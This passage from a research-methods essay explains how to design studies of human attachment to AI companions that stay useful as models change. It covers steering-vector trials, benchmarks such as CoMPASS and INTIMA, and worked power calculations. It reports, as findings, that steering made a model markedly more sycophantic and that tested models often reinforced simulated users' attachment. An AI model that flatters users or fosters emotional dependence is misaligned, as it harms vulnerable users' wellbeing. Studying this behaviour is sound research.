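Repetition may weaken whatever effect reminders have. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports that warnings about AI's accuracy did little to reduce people's trust in its answers. Some people took the warnings as a sign of honesty, and people who were used to AI products seemed to treat them as background text. Accuracy warnings differ from reminders that a chatbot isn't human, but people could also stop noticing a reminder that appears every three hours.

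The claim that reminders protect attached users is untested, and the closest experiment gives little reason to expect much from them. Children may be an exception. If Turkle is right that some believe there is a person inside the phone, a reminder would tell them something nearly all the British adults already knew. In the same experiment, telling people the chatbot's goal halved its influence, which suggests an alternative for adults. A companion app could similarly tell users if it was designed to keep them talking.

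## Designing studies that stay useful when models improve

If a trial of reminders began today, the developer might retire the model it uses before the results appear. Researchers can still design studies so that later readers can tell which results depended on the model, and so that the studies are easy to repeat with a new one.

### Comparing models of different sizes

Varying capability within one study is the most direct way to find out whether a result depends on it. In *Diminishing Returns of Intelligence* (Volf and Frederiksen, 2026), 19 people spent two minutes talking to each of three animated robot faces on a laptop, in random order. The faces ran on versions of the language model Qwen3-VL with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. People did not clearly prefer the largest model on intelligence, naturalness, enjoyment or humour.

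The title implies that extra size brings smaller and smaller benefits, but a study of 19 people can't show that. When everyone rates both of two models, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

*d* = (1.96 + 0.842) / √*n*

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, the 0.842 comes from the 80% chance, and *n* is the number of people. *d* is the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of that difference across people. For 19 people, *d* is 0.64, or about 0.68 after a correction for small samples. If the true *d* were 0.2, the study would have had about a 13% chance of finding the difference. An 80% chance would take about 200 people.

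The larger models also had little chance to show an advantage, because the researchers told all three to keep their replies under two sentences, and two minutes of small talk requires little memory or reasoning. Each model always had its own face colour, so a preference for one colour could have hidden a difference between models or created one. The effect of size can also be confused with the effect of training. In an earlier pilot, the smaller of two models seemed at least as intelligent as the larger, but only the smaller one had been trained to follow instructions.

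People who used AI more often tended to rank the 30-billion-parameter model higher for intelligence, with a correlation of 0.62. This result is exploratory and worth testing in a larger study, because the sample was so small that the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. If the link is real, differences between models will matter more as users gain experience.

### Varying one trait of the model

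A larger model differs from a smaller one in many ways. Researchers who suspect that a particular trait causes attachment can vary only that trait within one model. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, the month-long trial that varied how strongly a model sought a relationship.

A language model converts text into lists of numbers as it generates a reply. Kirk's team trained an extra list, called a steering vector, to add to these numbers at one stage of the process. Adding it made the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 joke, claim feelings and show a personal interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The team used the vector at five strengths: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1.

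Written instructions would have been simpler, but a model can stop following them when a user asks for something else. In simulated conversations where the user asked for a different manner, models given written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

The team recruited 2,028 British adults and randomly assigned about 400 to each dose. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team also randomized whether they discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions a month later.

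Enjoyment and attachment both peaked at a dose of +0.5 and were lower with the warmest model. On a 100-point scale, people with a relationship-seeking model scored on average 6 points higher on sadness at the end of the week's conversations than people with a relationship-avoiding one, and 10 points higher on feeling understood. Memory mostly made no difference, although people clearly noticed whether the model had it.

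Some effects changed over the month. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. A one-session study would have shown a gap nearly three times as large as the one that remained. Sadness rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose the model, so some of that rise may reflect the end of the study rather than a steadily deepening bond.

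In Kirk and colleagues' analysis of individuals, about 23% of participants liked the model less over time but grew sadder when conversations ended. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person followed this pattern. For people who got a relationship-seeking model and also discussed personal matters, it was about one more in every 11, compared with people who did neither. The researchers sorted people by the direction of their trends, however slight, so many of these cases may have been mild.

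The doses help readers apply the results to other models. The team scored 100 models from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale, and scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median 2025 model matched a dose of about +0.28. In a similar test, one unit of steering corresponded to about 2.4 points, so if the trend has continued, the median 2026 model would be near +0.7, a little past the peak. Researchers can check this rough extrapolation by scoring 2026 models.

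The trial's main weakness is that everyone talked to the same underlying model, which was far smaller than the leading ones even in 2025. Warmth that seemed excessive from Llama might seem natural from a more capable model, which would move the peak. Steering also made the model more sycophantic, or more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Its sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89% across a slightly wider range of doses, so flattery may explain part of the attachment.

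### People standing in for future machines

Steering can change a model's manner, but it can't add abilities the model lacks. A hidden human operator can supply those abilities, as when Ho's team had people play a chatbot in 2018. *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction* (Spitale, Stower and colleagues, 2023) covered 325 studies from 2020 to 2022. Hidden operators were the most common way of running the robot, used in 24% of the studies. Another 20% didn't report how the robot worked, so readers can't tell whether those children met a robot that ran on its own or one controlled by a person.

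Human operators are now less useful for text chat, because they type more slowly than a language model and can't recall a year of conversations word for word. They can still stand in for machines at tasks people do better. For example, the talking toy Gabbo handled pretend play badly, and an operator speaking through it could show how children might treat a toy that plays well.

A human operator can imitate a future machine only if it resembles a person. Operators also differ from one another and get tired, so researchers need to publish the operators' instructions and typical delays. They should also ask participants at the end who or what they thought they were talking to.

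### Keeping an old chatbot for comparison

Researchers can also keep a machine unchanged and measure how people's responses to it change over time. If people rate the same version of ELIZA lower in 2030 than in 2026, the drop can't be due to a change in the program.

Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of ChatGPT Exposure on User Interactions*, asked whether ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had changed how people responded to a chatbot designed to help smokers quit. Such a change would confound any comparison between chatbots tested before the release and those tested after it. The researchers could not assign people to use or avoid ChatGPT, so other differences between people or periods might explain a change.

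If everyone comes to rate a fixed baseline such as ELIZA near the bottom of the scale, its ratings can't fall much further, however much people change. A study would do better with two baselines, such as ELIZA and a downloadable language model from 2024.

A recent near-replication of a chatbot experiment shows how hard it is to explain a change in results without a series of comparisons. In the original study, *Menselijke chatbots*, Liebrecht and Van der Weegen (2019) had 125 people talk to a travel company's customer service chatbot. When the chatbot wrote in a conversational, human style, people felt more social presence, which in turn led them to see it as warmer and like the brand more. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) again found that the human style increased social presence and thereby liking for the brand. But the effects were generally smaller, and the style had no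 significant overall effect on warmth.

People in 2026 may be less impressed by a friendly chatbot than people were in 2019. The original estimates may also have been too high, as statistically significant results from small studies often are. With 125 people split between two styles, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.5 standard deviations or more. Repeating the studies every year or two would have helped to separate these explanations.

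### Testing more than one model

Many trials draw conclusions about "AI" after giving every participant the same model, but such a trial may mostly measure one company's training choices. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) scored how far eight models encouraged a simulated user's growing attachment, on a scale from 0 to 3. Models from the same company had similar scores regardless of size, but scores differed widely between companies, with averages ranging from 0.14 for Claude Haiku to 0.99 for an older version of Grok.

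More participants can't solve this problem. Suppose that the effect of an AI label varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.15, which is an invented figure. If *N* people are split evenly between two labels and spread over *m* models, the standard error of the average effect is:

√(0.15²/*m* + 4/*N*)

This comes to 0.17 with 800 people and one model, and 0.09 with the same 800 people spread over eight models. With only one model, it would not fall below 0.15 even with a million people.

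Rubin and colleagues used several models in their empathy research and found that the label mattered with each, which makes that result more likely to last. But dividing participants among models leaves few for each (100 in this example), so the study can't give a precise answer about any one model. A sample of today's models can also miss a change that comes with the next generation.

### What to save and what to report

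Later researchers can repeat a study only if its materials remain available. Singh and colleagues published their prompts, scoring code, all 800 conversations and a record of the exact model versions they used, so anyone can check their analysis. But the simulated user and the tested models run on companies' servers, and once the companies retire them, no one will be able to generate new conversations.

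Open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, avoid this problem. Kirk's team used one for the conversations, but GPT-4o wrote the summaries that served as the model's memory, so repeating that part of the trial exactly depends on OpenAI. Researchers should check every component for such dependence, including any model that scores the answers.

People who confide in a chatbot may not want strangers to read what they wrote. An archive open only to approved researchers would preserve more of these conversations than a public file with the personal details removed.

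Without agreed reporting rules, robot studies often leave out basic information. Of the studies that Spitale and colleagues reviewed, 43% did not report how long children spent with the robot, and 24% gave neither an average age nor an age range. Only 3% of the papers had registered their hypotheses in advance. The median sample was 25 children, which is enough to detect a difference between two groups only if it exceeds about 1.1 standard deviations. The team offers a checklist to improve reporting, and *What and How Are We Reporting in HRI?* (2022) adds recommendations on recruitment, payment and gender in research on human-robot interaction.

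The near-replication of the Dutch chatbot study also includes a checklist, which the researchers based on their own experience of repeating someone else's work. For a study of attachment to a language model, a useful record would include at least:

- the exact model version, the dates of use and the memory settings
- the full hidden instructions to the model
- what participants heard about their partner, and what they believed by the end
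- how often participants had used chatbots before, and for what
- any change to the product or its rules during the study.

With these details, a later reader can judge which of the five ways of ageing has affected a result. Good reporting can't make different studies comparable, though. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 86 studies of robots that use language models and found that the work was mostly exploratory and that set-ups, methods and measures varied widely. Teams that want to compare results over time need to ask at least a few of the same questions, word for word.

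### Deciding in advance when to repeat a study

Most replications happen when someone happens to have the time and interest. *AI-Mediated Communication*, another entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists one attempt to replicate a 2019 study of the same name, with a mixed outcome. The replication appeared in a 2023 paper on eleven years of student replication projects, so it was a teaching exercise rather than part of a plan to keep up with the technology.

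A standing panel would make it routine to repeat a study. Researchers would question the same people every few months, as Folk and Dunn did for a year, to see how individuals change. They would also keep recruiting new people to see how first meetings with a chatbot change over time. At each round, they could randomly assign some of the newcomers to talk to either a current model or a fixed old one.

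The researchers should also publish in advance the conditions under which they will repeat an experiment in full. They might choose a one-point rise in relationship-seeking on the ten-point scale that Kirk's team used, a new form of memory in a major product, or two years without a repeat. Without such a rule, they are likely to repeat the experiments whose findings they already doubt, so reports of surprising failures will accumulate while popular findings go unchecked.

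Answering questions about loneliness every few months may change how panel members think about it, as may have happened in De Freitas's one-week trial. People whose lives are going badly may also drop out, which would make chatbots look safer than they are.

### Benchmarks of companion behaviour

A trial takes months, but researchers can run an automated benchmark on a new model the day it comes out. One such benchmark, *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025), contains 368 prompts based on psychological theory and user data. It classifies each reply by whether it reinforces companionship, maintains a boundary or does neither. In all the models tested, replies that reinforced companionship were much more common than replies that maintained a boundary.

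A single reply can't show how a model's behaviour changes over a conversation. Singh and colleagues describe another benchmark, AnthroBench, in which a simulated user talks to the model for five turns. For nine of the 14 human-like behaviours it tracks, at least half of the instances appeared only after the first turn.

The simulated users in CoMPASS put more pressure on the model being tested. A language model plays one of four characters, such as Ray, a 58-year-old widowed retiree who starts with small talk. Over as many as 12 turns, Ray might come to treat the chatbot as one of the most important relationships in his life. Two other language models then judge every reply. The two judges ranked the eight tested models almost identically, but one scored the highest model as encouraging attachment about seven times as much as the lowest, while the other scored it as only 2.4 times as much.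 Their scores also led to different conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the size of any gap between models.

Benchmarks also differ in what they count as good. *CompanionBench* (2026), which tests models in Chinese and English, tries to distinguish real support from a show of warmth, for instance by checking whether a model challenges the user when appropriate. Models built for role-play were the most immersive but ranked near the bottom.

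None of these scores measures what happens to a person. Kirk's trial found the strongest attachment at a moderate dose, so the model that scores highest for relationship-seeking won't necessarily create the strongest bonds. Simulated users are also unusually stubborn. CoMPASS instructs them to keep escalating even if the chatbot suggests talking to real people, whereas a real person in Ray's position might ring his brother. AnthroBench compared its measurements with the responses of 1,101 people, but no such check exists yet for CoMPASS.

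Researchers could measure how benchmark scores relate to people's attachment by running a trial with several models whose scores differ widely. They could then estimate how much attachment changes with each benchmark point, and use that estimate to predict the effect of a new model. They would need a new trial if the new model scored outside the range of the first one, or had abilities that the benchmark doesn't measure. They should also keep the old conversations and rescore them whenever they replace the judge, to check whether the new judge scores more harshly.

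### A worked example

Suppose researchers want to know whether people still feel less close to a partner when told it is an AI, and whether this depends on the model or the user. They recruit equal numbers of people with little and with much experience of personal conversations with chatbots. They randomly assign each person to talk to either an open-weight model from 2024 or a leading model from 2026, and separately randomize whether the person is told that the partner is an AI or a human. This gives eight groups. Everyone chats for 20 minutes and then rates how close they feel to the partner, in a session that lasts half an hour.

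To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, each group needs:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / 0.2² ≈ 393

Measuring the average effect of the label therefore requires 786 people. Eight groups of 99 would be enough, because the comparison includes everyone, whichever model they used.

A change in the label's effect between models is harder to detect. Researchers must estimate the effect separately for each model with half the people, which doubles the variance of each estimate. Subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again, so they need four times as many people, or about 393 in each of the eight groups. The costs below assume pay of £12 an hour, as in Kirk's trial, and leave out fees, dropouts and the cost of running the models. The last column assumes about five hours per person over four weeks.

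| What the study should detect | People | One session | Four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| An average label effect of 0.2 | 792 | £4,752 | £47,520 |
| A change of 0.2 in the label effect between models | 3,144 | £18,864 | £188,640 |
| A change of 0.1 in the label effect between models | 12,560 | £75,360 | £753,600 |
| A difference of 0.2 in that change between new and experienced users | 12,560 | £75,360 | £753,600 |

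The real effect may be even smaller than 0.2. The research blog Data Colada twice repeated an experiment on anthropomorphism and choosing a laptop. The effect was 0.45 in the original study, but 0.09 and 0.10 in the repeats. The sample of 3,144 people in the second row would also be large enough to detect an average label effect of 0.1, so it is the most sensible sample size for a first study.

The researchers could save money by having each person talk to both models. A sample of 786 people would be enough to detect a change of 0.2 in the label effect if each person's two ratings correlate at 0.5. But people who have just used the newer model may find the older one worse than they would if they had used it alone.

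The four-week version would need different labels, because it would be wrong to let people confide for a month in an AI they believe is human. It could compare people who are told once that their partner is an AI with people who are reminded regularly. That would also test the assumption behind laws that require such reminders.

Now suppose that the one-session study is finished and a new model comes out. Some of its conclusions would last longer than others:

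| Conclusion | Once a new model is out |
|---|---|
| The label lowers closeness by the same amount with both models | Likely to hold, because a large change in capability made no difference |
| The label matters less to experienced users | May well hold, but the average effect could shrink as people gain experience |
| People feel closer to the 2026 model than to the 2024 one | Still true of those two models, but no guide to how close people will feel to the next |
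| The average closeness score for the 2026 model | Out of date as a description of current AI |

The conclusion in the first row requires both a non-significant difference and a precise estimate. With 3,144 people, the margin of error on the change between models is about 0.14, so a result near zero would rule out a large change but not a small one. The conclusion about experience is less secure because the researchers didn't assign people different amounts of experience, and those who often confide in chatbots may have cared less about who was listening before they ever used one.

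The researchers could update the study without repeating all of it by assigning new participants to either the new model or the saved 2024 one, with the same labels and questions. If people rate the 2024 model as they did before, the researchers can reasonably compare the new model with the earlier results. If those ratings have changed, people have probably changed too, and the researchers should repeat the whole study.
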